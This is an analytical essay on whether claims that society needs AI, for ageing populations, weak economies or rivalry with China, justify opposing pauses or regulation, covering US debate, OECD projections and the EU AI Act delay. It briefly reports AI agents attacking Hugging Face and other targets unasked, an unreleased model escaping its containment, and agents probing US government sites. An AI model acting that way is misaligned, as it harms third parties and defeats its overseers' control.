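# How the belief that society needs AI affects willingness to pause or restrict it

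## What a claim of necessity says and what a pause would stop

Politicians, company heads and commentators often defend fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by arguing that society needs it. They warn that unless AI arrives soon, ageing countries will run out of carers, weak economies will stay weak and armies will fall behind their rivals. A necessity claim is the argument that a society faces a crisis only AI can avert, so restricting AI would do too much harm. People who accept such a claim have a reason to oppose a pause, meaning a temporary stop to training or releasing AI models above a stated level of capability or computing power. They may also have a reason to oppose a slowdown, meaning any measure that lowers the pace of development without stopping it.

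On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and those in training to surpass them. Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing down that week, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

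That Sunday, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On the Tuesday, he told reporters that a moratorium would lose the country its edge over China, with serious implications for national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

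The reply does not quite meet the proposal. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take the time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Nor did Johnson object to slower progress as such. If the companies wanted to slow down, they should, he said, so long as Congress did not make them. That is odd if the worry is China, because a slowdown that costs the United States its lead does so whoever orders it. (A company can drop a voluntary limit faster than Congress can repeal a law, but that is a point about flexibility, not about need.)

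### The four premises

To see where such an argument is strong and where it is weak, it helps to write it out. A necessity claim against a particular restriction needs four premises:

- Crisis premise: the society faces a serious harm, and the harm is real.
- Relief premise: AI would reduce that harm, and would do so in time.
- Substitute premise: no substitute, that is, no other way of meeting the same need, would be adequate.
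- Removal premise: the restriction under discussion would take away the AI that does the relieving, or delay it until too late.

If all four are true, the restriction leaves the crisis in place. The restriction may still be justified if it guards against something worse, so deciding whether it is a mistake requires comparing the two harms.

In a hypothetical country, the number of people over 80 will double in twenty years while the number of working-age adults falls. The health minister opposes a two-year pause on training larger AI models, arguing that without AI nobody will look after the old.

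The crisis premise fails if people in their eighties stay healthy for longer than the minister assumes, so that the number who need daily help barely rises. The relief premise fails if the software writes up care notes very well but no machine can safely lift a frail person out of a bath, or if such a machine arrives a decade after the shortage peaks. The substitute premise fails if higher wages would fill the vacant posts, or if the country could recruit carers from abroad. Old people would still need care, and AI might provide some of it, but it would be one option among several. Finally, suppose the care homes rely on a scheduling program that runs on a model that went on sale last year. The pause would not affect that program, so the minister may be right about everything else and still have no argument against this pause.

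In practice, a premise may be only partly true. Higher wages might fill half the posts, in which case AI would be needed only for the other half and restricting it would do correspondingly less harm. Doubts about separate premises also add up. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only about a 41 per cent chance to all four being true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises are probably not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how an argument can be more likely than not to fail even when each premise is probably true.

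Johnson named the crisis and largely assumed the rest of the claim. He rejected one possible substitute for speed, a transnational agency to regulate AI, but did not explain why slowing down, rather than stopping, would lose the lead. Amodei claims that a coordinated slowdown could allow time for safety work without giving up the American advantage.

### Inevitability, benefit and dependence

Necessity claims usually come mixed with other arguments, sometimes in a single sentence. In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason has the form of a necessity claim, and "infeasible" is a separate claim about whether a pause could be carried out.

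An inevitability claim is that AI will be developed whatever anyone decides, so restricting it is futile. If that is true, the removal premise is false, because a restriction that stops nothing can't deprive anyone of AI. The inevitability and necessity claims are compatible only if they concern different actors, as in the argument that somebody will build AI anyway, so our side must build it first. Most discussion of China takes this form, which makes the necessity claim depend on a forecast of what a rival government would do.

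People also disagree about how inevitable AI is. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about its future is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes where that is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies took a middle position by signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. On this view, restriction is hard today but not futile, because it might become easier.

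AI's arrival can also be inevitable without its date being fixed. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Eight months later he was asking the industry to go through it more slowly, which doesn't contradict his earlier claim.

A claim that AI would bring benefits is weaker than a claim that society needs it, though it can be just as moving. Benefits still have to be weighed against risks, while a necessity claim, if it succeeds, leaves much less to weigh. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. This is a serious argument that delaying a technology does harm, because people get its benefits later or not at all. For a patient who will die before the cure exists,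 there is little difference between a benefit and a necessity. The difference is larger for a society, because the argument does not imply that only AI could find the cures or that the country faces a crisis without them. Amodei makes the argument in an essay that calls for slower progress.

Dependence, by contrast, means that an economy, army or public already relies on a technology and would suffer from losing it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity. This is good evidence of demand but poor evidence of dependence, because it doesn't show how badly the subscribers would manage without the product. Even real dependence supports only a case against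 withdrawing a technology. If a hospital could not function without this year's model, that would be a reason to keep the model available, but it would not show that the hospital needs next year's.

### What a restriction stops

Restriction covers pauses, slowdowns, bans, licensing and binding safety rules. Many proposed restrictions on frontier AI are precautionary regulation, meaning limits imposed on a technology before its harm is proved. Amodei's case for slowing down is an example. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the startup Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

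Claims that AI is necessary have an advantage against this sort of regulation because people can already see the shortage, while the disaster has not happened. This advantage is partly an illusion, because the idea that AI will relieve the shortage is often as much a forecast as the disaster is.

How much relief a restriction would remove depends on what it restricts. Governments and companies can choose from at least five things: the training of more capable models, the release of finished ones, particular uses, the construction of data centres, and the date safety rules take effect.

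Training is the usual target of a pause, and OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show on a small scale what stopping it does. The company paused frontier training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in late September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company later resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and its own staff's use of its most advanced models. The pause did not cover the models that customers already used. The company held its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September,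 during the pause, and an Associated Press photograph of attendees later ran with Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A pause on training new models leaves today's models running. It might even give them more computing capacity, if a company can move the idle chips from training to serving customers. So the removal premise is false of a training pause for any need that present AI can meet, unless the rule is so broad that it forbids developers to retrain an existing model to repair a fault.

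It is hard for someone who claims AI is necessary to defend both premises at once. Tools that already work support the relief premise, but a training pause would not remove them. The removal premise holds for models that do not exist yet, but nobody can show that those models would do the job. One can avoid this problem by arguing from a trend or from a relative need, most obviously military advantage. Keeping its current models does little for a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival whose models are improving, so even a short pause could matter. In care for the old, by contrast, a two-year pause would postpone better software by roughly two years. That delay is a real drawback but seldom a decisive one, unless the shortage becomes critical within those two years.

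A limit on release applies after a model has been built and keeps it from the public until it passes some test or review. The review delays any relief the model would bring, though older models stay on sale in the meantime. A government could still use the unreleased model for its own defence while hospitals wait for it.

The removal premise can be most plainly true of rules about particular uses. A ban on AI that monitors patients at night would remove all such systems, including those that already work, and a care home that relies on them would lose them as soon as it took effect. The ban would leave every other use alone. A minister could therefore reasonably cite the shortage of carers against this ban, but not against a ban on AI-generated political advertising.

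Data centres are harder to judge because companies use them both to train new models and to run existing ones. A limit on building them would slow the development of frontier models and, as use grows, make today's AI scarcer. That scarcity might resemble OpenAI's freeze on new Pro subscriptions, when existing customers kept their service and newcomers had to wait. The remaining capacity might go to whoever pays most instead of to the hospital, so the removal premise has some force here. How much force it has depends on whether developers can build elsewhere and whether someone can give urgent uses priority.

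An industry may also argue that society needs AI when it asks a legislature to delay safety rules that have already passed. Rules that require tests, reports or audits make an AI product unavailable only if its developer cannot comply by the deadline or decides that compliance is not worth the expense. An industry that makes this argument should therefore be able to name the product that would disappear and the people who would miss it, which the general claim that society needs AI does not do.

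Both sides drew some of these distinctions in September 2026. Johnson, who rejected a moratorium, told reporters that the country needed independent auditors and transparency from developers. Amodei, who also rejects a pause, has proposed legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Both invoke necessity to oppose a stop, but both accept measures short of one. They disagree mainly about whether the law should set the pace of AI development.

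### Soundness and influence

Any necessity claim raises two questions. The first is whether it is sound, with all four premises true of the restriction in dispute. The second is whether it makes citizens and governments less willing to restrict AI. The answers can differ, because a parliament or voters may be swayed by a claim with a false premise or be unmoved by a sound one.

The American debate shows how hard it is to tell from politics whether the belief that society needs AI affects willingness to restrict it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled in the United States by the end of November 2026, though Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both chambers of Congress in January. One reason given for doing little was the need to stay ahead of China. Johnson gave others,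 saying that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than the people building it.

Some observers do not believe the stated reasons. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom industry expert, told the state newspaper *Global Times* that US officials simply aim to keep their country's technological dominance, and that the companies all want others to slow down while they keep going (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A Chinese state paper has its own interest in that reading, but any politician who would have opposed a moratorium anyway may cite a crisis without being moved by it. Telling whether politicians are persuaded by such a claim or only citing it takes other evidence, such as experiments in which only some people hear the claim, or cases in which a government heard it and still restricted the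 technology.

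## The claim that ageing societies need AI

In January 2026 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that "if we didn't have AI, we'd be in a panic right now" about the economy (*Marc Andreessen*, 2026). He said that American productivity has for decades grown about half as fast as it did between 1940 and 1970, and that birth rates in many countries, including China, are too low to keep the population steady. With fewer workers and little new technology, he argued, economies would shrink, so AI and robots are arriving "precisely when we actually need them".

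Andreessen was not arguing against a pause in that passage, but other commentators have used population ageing to argue against one. *AI Takes Our Jobs Away*, an opinion piece by Sändig for the German technology site heise, likens moratoriums on AI to an immune reaction that hurts the body more than the disease would. In April 2026 J. T. Young, a columnist for RealClearMarkets, cited America's falling ratio of workers to retirees to argue against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause AI development.

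### How much ageing slows growth

An economy's output grows at roughly the growth rate of hours worked plus the growth rate of output per hour. If hours fall by 0.5% a year and output per hour rises by 1.5%, output grows by about 1%. Ageing slows growth in hours, and AI is supposed to speed up growth in output per hour. But living standards depend on output per person, and a country that loses a tenth of both its hours and its people is no poorer per head. Ageing hurts living standards because people keep consuming for many years after they retire.

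The 38 mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000. They now have 33 and will have 52 by 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). In a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2025), Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues estimated how ageing will affect growth if output per worker keeps growing as it did from 2006 to 2019 and people of each age and sex keep entering and leaving work at today's rates. Under these assumptions, growth in output per person falls from 1.0% a year to an average of 0.6% between 2024 and 2060. By 2060, output per person is 14% lower than if employment had kept growing at its old rate.

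That is a serious loss, but "panic" is a strong word for it. In the same projection, the share of the population in work falls only from 48.1% to 46.2%, which takes about 0.1 percentage points a year off growth. Most of the slowdown has another cause: the share in work used to rise, which added to growth, and it will no longer do so. If we compare the projection with a world in which the share simply stays at today's level, ageing makes people about 4% poorer in 2060, not 14%. (The chapter also warns that output per person flatters the future, because pensions and health care will take a growing part of it.)

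The effects of ageing vary widely between countries. South Korea's working-age population is projected to fall by 46% by 2060, and the share of people in work in Spain and Slovakia by about ten percentage points. In Ireland and the United States, growth per person barely changes. The argument is therefore weaker for the United States, which is one of the countries that ageing slows least. Young cites a projection that the American population will start to fall in 2033, but that projection assumes no immigration. An American pause would also keep new models from people in South Korea and Italy, however, so their need for AI is some reason not to pause even if America's need is small.

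### What productivity can do for pensions

Suppose a country has two workers for every retiree, each worker earns 100, and a pension is half a wage, or 50. Each worker pays 25 towards the pension and keeps 75. If the ratio falls to 1.5 workers per retiree, each worker's share of the same pension rises to 33.3. To pay that and still keep 75, a worker has to earn 108.3, which is 8.3% more. Over 25 years, that is about 0.3% a year.

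The OECD's ratios lead to much the same result. If everyone of working age had a job and everyone over 65 drew a pension of half today's wage, the move from 33 to 52 older people per 100 people of working age would raise each worker's payment from 16.5% to 26% of today's wage. Wages would have to rise by 9.5% to cover the increase, or a little under 0.4% a year. The projection by Bassanini and colleagues already assumes that output per worker grows by roughly 0.7% a year without any extra boost from AI. If wages keep pace with that, their growth would more than cover the higher pension payments.

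But many countries raise pensions as wages rise. If a pension is always half the current wage and there are 1.5 workers per retiree, each worker must give up a third of their pay to fund pensions, however productive they become. AI could make both workers and pensioners richer, but it could not bring the tax rate back to 25%. Wages would have to rise by 12.5%, about 0.5% a year, for workers to take home the 75 they had before. To lower the rate, the country would have to raise the number of workers per retiree, make pensions less generous, or raise money from something other than wages.

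The last option may matter a good deal with AI. The example assumes that higher productivity leads to higher wages. If most of the gain went to the owners of the machines, a pension system that taxes only wages would get little of it, and the government would have to tax profits as well. So when someone says that AI will save pensions, it's fair to ask how the gains would reach the pension system.

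### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The pension calculations so far have taken yearly productivity growth as given. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens if that growth depends on people producing new ideas. In its models, the outcome is bleaker than in the pension calculations, because living standards stagnate as the population shrinks.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. One computer makes one worker more productive, but one good design for a computer can help everybody. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas. In the simplest version of the model, the stock grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

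growth rate of knowledge = α × N

Here N is the population and α measures how good people are at finding ideas. If N is constant, knowledge and income grow at a constant rate for ever. If N shrinks by a fraction η each year, the growth rate shrinks by the same fraction each year, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount. Income per person levels off at

y* = y₀ × e^(g/η)

where y₀ is today's income and g is today's growth rate. With growth starting at 1% a year and the population falling by 1% a year, income stops at about 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles towards nothing.

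In a second version, each new idea is harder to find than the last, as research on productivity suggests. Income then levels off only 60 to 90% above today's, and knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its final level.

AI that does routine work would affect long-run income very differently from AI that does research. If AI took over enough routine tasks to double what each person produces, everyone would be twice as rich, but the flow of new ideas would still dry up and income would still level off, at twice the level. Routine automation could help indirectly by freeing people to do research. AI that finds new ideas would make up for the missing people directly. If the combined number of human and machine researchers stopped falling, income would never hit a ceiling. In the version of the model where ideas get harder to find, that number would have to keep growing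 to hold the growth rate steady, but machine researchers are easier to add than human ones because software can be copied.

Jones named this possibility in 2022 and has since become more impressed by it. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) described giving a reasoning model a problem that takes an hour or two at the whiteboard and getting the right answer in five minutes. But he also warned that AI may be just the next big idea needed to keep American income per person growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers did not lift growth above that trend. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of the "weak links", the steps that slow down all the others, so the large gains will take longer to arrive.

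This version of the argument from ageing bears most directly on a training pause. A pause would hold back machines that can replace a shrinking body of scientists, because frontier companies are still trying to build them. Those machines are also close to the self-improving AI that worries Amodei, so the benefit and the danger come from the same ability.

The argument is weak against a short pause, because a problem that takes a century to develop can usually wait two years for its solution. Jones does describe a point of no return, after which even the best policy cannot rescue growth, but it concerns policies to raise birth rates, and in the model it arrives only when productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year. The argument is stronger against a permanent ban on AI that does research, and anyone who proposes such a ban should be able to answer it.

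### Robots in factories and nursing homes

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) compared countries in *Demographics and Automation* and found that those ageing faster install more industrial robots. Differences in ageing alone account for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. They argue that factories rely on middle-aged workers for manual production, and when these workers become scarce, machines that replace them become worth buying.

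The finding helps Andreessen's case because it shows that automation responds to a shortage of workers. It also gives a reason to doubt that frontier AI is the only remedy, since the machines were mostly ordinary industrial robots. But those robots have limits. South Korea has more than 1,000 of them per 10,000 employees, the most in the world, and Sändig reports that its potential growth is still heading towards zero by 2050.

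Factory robots also do not do care work, such as washing and dressing people, which is where an ageing country's demand for labour grows. Japan has subsidised care robots for years, and two studies of its nursing homes reach rather different conclusions. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) used regional differences in subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from existing differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes that adopted robots went on to employ more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. But a technology that attracts people to care work by making it more bearable relieves a shortage in one workplace without necessarily reducing the number of carers the country needs.

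James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) is less encouraging. Wright did fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was trying out a lifting machine called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and the humanoid Pepper. The staff gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper could lead an exercise class, but only if a carer stood beside it and copied its movements for the residents. The robots saved work but also created it, because staff had to look after them.

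The two studies show that one cannot assume each robot delivered will replace a carer. However, both describe older machines, and better robots built with today's AI may produce different results.

Ron Hetrick, a labour economist at the data firm Lightcast, objects more broadly that the shortages are in physical work, while AI is best at work done on a screen. This seems right about care and building, which is a problem for anyone who expects a chatbot to fill the gap, but it is less clear as a general rule. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares what jobs demand with what AI can do, and distinguishes jobs exposed to language systems from those exposed to robotics. On its scale, where a higher score means a job is further out of AI's reach, factory jobs scored 2.0, food preparation 2.5 and legal jobs 5.8, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could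 there be an upside?*. These scores measure potential exposure, not actual replacement, but they rate some physical work as more exposed than legal work.

AI could also help with physical work indirectly. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs. Ivanova (2024), in *Top labor economist says don’t believe the AI doom narrative*, describes Autor's hope that AI will let people with less training take on tasks now reserved for experts, much as nurse practitioners took on some of the work of doctors. An ageing country could then staff its clinics with fewer doctors. Office workers whose tasks AI has taken over could also move into care, if they are willing and are retrained. But an OECD working paper, *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, points out that AI's benefits depend on people changing jobs and learning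 new skills, and that people in older societies may do less of both.

### Migration, later retirement and women's work

Andreessen expects rich countries to admit fewer immigrants and gives this as another reason why they need AI. He may be right, but countries choose how many immigrants to admit. If a country turns workers away and then finds it has no alternative to AI, its own policy is partly responsible.

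More migration would help less than its supporters may hope. Bassanini and colleagues estimate that if the typical OECD country raised net migration to 0.61% of its population a year, it would gain 0.13 percentage points of annual growth per person compared with having no net migration. Raising migration much further would require large-scale housing and language teaching, and would risk a political backlash. Sändig reports that in Germany 1.2 to 1.3 million people will retire each year over the next 15 to 20 years while about 800,000 young people start work, a gap that would remain even with the immigration expected in optimistic forecasts.

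Later retirement does more in many countries. Sixty-year-olds in the OECD can expect to live 23 more years, 17 of them in full health. If every country kept older people in work as well as the best tenth of OECD countries do, about half of the countries would gain at least 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In France, Italy and Spain, this alone could offset the whole slowdown due to ageing. Closing the employment gap between men and women would add another 0.2 points across the OECD, though some of that gain comes from older women. Both changes would be difficult. For women to match men, their employment rate would have to rise from 67% to almost 82%, and someone else would have to do more of the unpaid caring.

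Bassanini and colleagues calculate that countries which got two-thirds of the way to these ambitious targets would recover 70% of the lost growth. Output per person would then grow by 0.9% a year instead of 0.6%. To recover the rest, AI or anything else that raises productivity would need to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

In its editorial to the same *Outlook*, the OECD calls AI "by no means a substitute or silver bullet for a lack of human workers". The chapter supports this by pointing out that computers revived productivity growth in a few countries in the 1990s, while the long decline continued in much of Asia and continental Europe. This is a reason for caution, not proof, and the OECD wrote it in 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI. The next section covers how much AI will add to productivity. But the OECD's conclusion that growth cannot hold up without more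 older people, women and migrants in work is also a claim of necessity, and deserves the same scrutiny as Andreessen's.

The substitutes are weakest in East Asia. Japanese and Korean people already work late into life, so later retirement would add less than 0.05 points a year in either country. Japan and Korea therefore have the strongest case of any ageing society for saying that they need AI.

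### The laws in Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have both passed general laws on AI, and neither law gives ageing as its purpose. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The government said it was needed because Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI and many of its people felt uneasy about it. The Act describes AI as a foundation for economic development, a source of efficiency in business and government, and a technology that matters for national security. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, aims to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. These texts are better evidence for a fear of falling behind than for a belief that ageing makes AI indispensable, though a government can worry about its shrinking workforce without saying so in a law, and a shortage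 of workers is an obvious reason to want efficiency.

Japan's AI Act, fully in force since September 2025, restricts almost nothing. Companies may train and release models of any size without a licence. They are asked to cooperate with government policy, and the government may investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the Act sets no fines. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and crime, still apply to AI.

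South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and goes further. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage risks and provide human oversight where AI has a large effect on people's lives, as in health care or hiring. Developers of models trained with very large computing power have extra safety duties. But the Act contains no pause or cap on training, and it exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

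South Korea has the worse demographic outlook of the two countries by most measures, yet it chose the stricter law. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides age. But the Korean case shows that a government with an unusually strong reason to want AI can still impose binding rules on it, as long as the rules are not expensive to follow.

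## The claim that stagnant economies need AI

Someone who says that a weak economy needs AI may mean that AI will restore growth by letting each worker produce more, or that growth already depends on companies' spending on chips and data centres, so slowing AI would cause a recession. Both claims are about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, and people often confuse them. They need different evidence, because a spending boom raises GDP while it lasts even if what companies build turns out to be useless.

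### Europe's missing productivity

Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and president of the European Central Bank, argued for growth in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. Labour productivity in the European Union (EU) rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributes the decline mostly to Europe's failure to profit from the internet. Outside the main computing and communications industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the EU between 2000 and 2019. From 2013, it grew faster in the EU.

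Ageing makes the gap more urgent. By 2040 the EU will be losing nearly two million workers a year, and if productivity keeps growing at 0.7% a year, as it has since 2015, total output will be no higher in 2050 than it is now. Europe also wants to rearm, decarbonise and digitalise, which would require extra investment of about 5% of GDP every year. Draghi calls this "an existential challenge" and sees AI as a second chance to benefit from a major new technology, after Europe missed out on one in the 1990s.

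The crisis premise is well supported here, but the substitute premise is not, and much of the evidence against it comes from Draghi. *The future of European competitiveness* cites an estimate that the remaining barriers to trade between member states cost Europe around 10% of its potential GDP. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and young firms that want to expand face different rules in each country. Draghi calls the need for higher productivity existential, but AI is only one of many proposed ways to raise it, and he concedes that estimates of its effect on productivity across the whole economy are "still uncertain".

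In 2023, 30% of large businesses in the EU had adopted AI, but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones had. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) argues that the economic impact of AI comes mainly from its spread across firms, not from breakthroughs at the frontier. If so, Europe could gain for years from wider use of existing models, which a pause on training would not prevent.

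Draghi wants Europe to build frontier models too. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech given a year after the report, Draghi (2025) counted 40 large foundation models (general models on which other products are built) from the United States in the previous year, 15 from China and three from the EU. A pause that bound everyone would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, so it should not be the main worry for a region that is behind. A pause in Europe alone would be worse for Europe's few developers, though other European firms could still buy American models.

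### How Europe delayed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act is one restriction that people have opposed with this argument. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans on the most harmful practices took effect early. The rules for "high-risk" systems, which require providers to manage risks and show that their products comply, were due on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. They were due a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. These rules restrict particular uses of AI, which is quite different from restricting the training of frontier models.

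In the September 2025 speech, Draghi said that the early rules, including the bans, had taken effect without major complications, but he asked for the high-risk stage to be paused "until we better understand the drawbacks". He was applying precaution to the regulation rather than to AI, wanting to suspend it before anyone had proved that it did harm. Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported that businesses had already called repeatedly for the EU to "stop the clock". By the end of the month the Commission had not ruled out a delay of up to a year, which the SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025) attributed to heavy lobbying and fears of falling behind the United States and China.

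On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains how the proposal would delay the Act's high-risk rules. Companies show that they comply with the Act largely by following technical standards, and those standards were late. The high-risk rules would therefore start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. If the tools never became available, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

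The European Parliament adopted *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) on 16 June, and the member states' governments approved it on 29 June. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. They keep the two latest dates and drop the link to the standards, so the high-risk rules will take effect 16 months late for stand-alone systems and 12 months late for products.

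The official reasons vary by document. Those that set the agenda emphasize competitiveness. The Commission's February 2025 communication, *A simpler and faster Europe*, made it the purpose of cutting regulatory burdens, and in October 2025 the heads of government asked for simpler digital rules to keep the EU competitive. The law itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives more practical reasons for its new dates. Its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) cite late standards, the slow creation of national authorities and higher-than-expected compliance costs. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's European association, also bases its argument on missing standards and guidance.

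The technical reason for delay is legitimate because it is unfair to punish a company for failing to meet a standard that nobody has written. Someone who wanted strict AI rules could support a delay on that ground alone. But this reason supports the Commission's proposal better than the final law. If the standards had been ready in January 2027, the proposal would have applied the rules for stand-alone systems that July. The law gives companies until December regardless of when the standards are ready. Fixed dates make planning easier, which is a reasonable but separate argument for them.

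The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The higher figure is about a thousandth of one per cent of the EU's annual output of around €18 trillion. The estimate may well be too low, because it covers administrative costs and leaves out any useful product that the old deadline would have kept off the market. But the Commission did no separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". This is hard to reconcile with presenting the delay as an answer to an existential challenge, since merely technical changes won't rescue European growth and any changes important enough to do so should have been assessed.

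EU lawmakers did not accept the competitiveness argument on every point. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the law as a broad pause on AI regulation. The amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but the final law only softens it. However, high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly. Delaying the rules therefore exempts more products, and part of that effect will last beyond 2028.

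### Why forecasts of AI's effect differ so much

Whether Europe or anyone else needs AI for growth depends on how much growth it would bring, and economists' answers differ by a factor of about twenty. Many of the estimates rest on the same piece of arithmetic:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks AI takes over or speeds up × average cost saving on those tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumed that AI would save about 27% of labour costs on each of these tasks, or 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

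At the high end of mainstream forecasts, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade once it was in wide use. Their estimate is based on AI taking over about a quarter of all work, and it assumes that most displaced workers would find other productive jobs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other plausible numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68.

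So most of the disagreement is about how many tasks will be worth handing to AI, and how soon. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to pay for a custom system. A general model rented by the month is much cheaper to try. His estimate of cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. Both inputs now look too low, and so does his forecast. But the high forecasts assume that firms will reorganise their work around AI fairly quickly, and Europe's adoption figures give little support to that.

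In January 2026 Anthropic published an estimate, based on how people use Claude, that American labour productivity would grow about 1.8 percentage points a year faster if everyone adopted current-generation models over ten years. The estimate fell to roughly 1 point after allowing for tasks at which the model fails. Anthropic sells Claude, and its method doesn't count the time people spend checking the output. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more cautious, and in July 2026 still saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains" (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*).

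Draghi's argument depends heavily on which forecast is right. If the American forecasts applied to Europe, AI would raise the EU's productivity growth from 0.7% a year to less than 0.8% at Acemoglu's figure, and removing the barriers inside the single market would be worth about fifteen times as much as a decade of AI. At Goldman's figure, growth would rise to 2.2%, and ten years of that extra growth would add about 16% to output, more than removing the barriers would. Anyone who says AI has no substitute is therefore relying on a forecast from the upper part of the range.

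### Barnett's argument that a pause would stop growth itself

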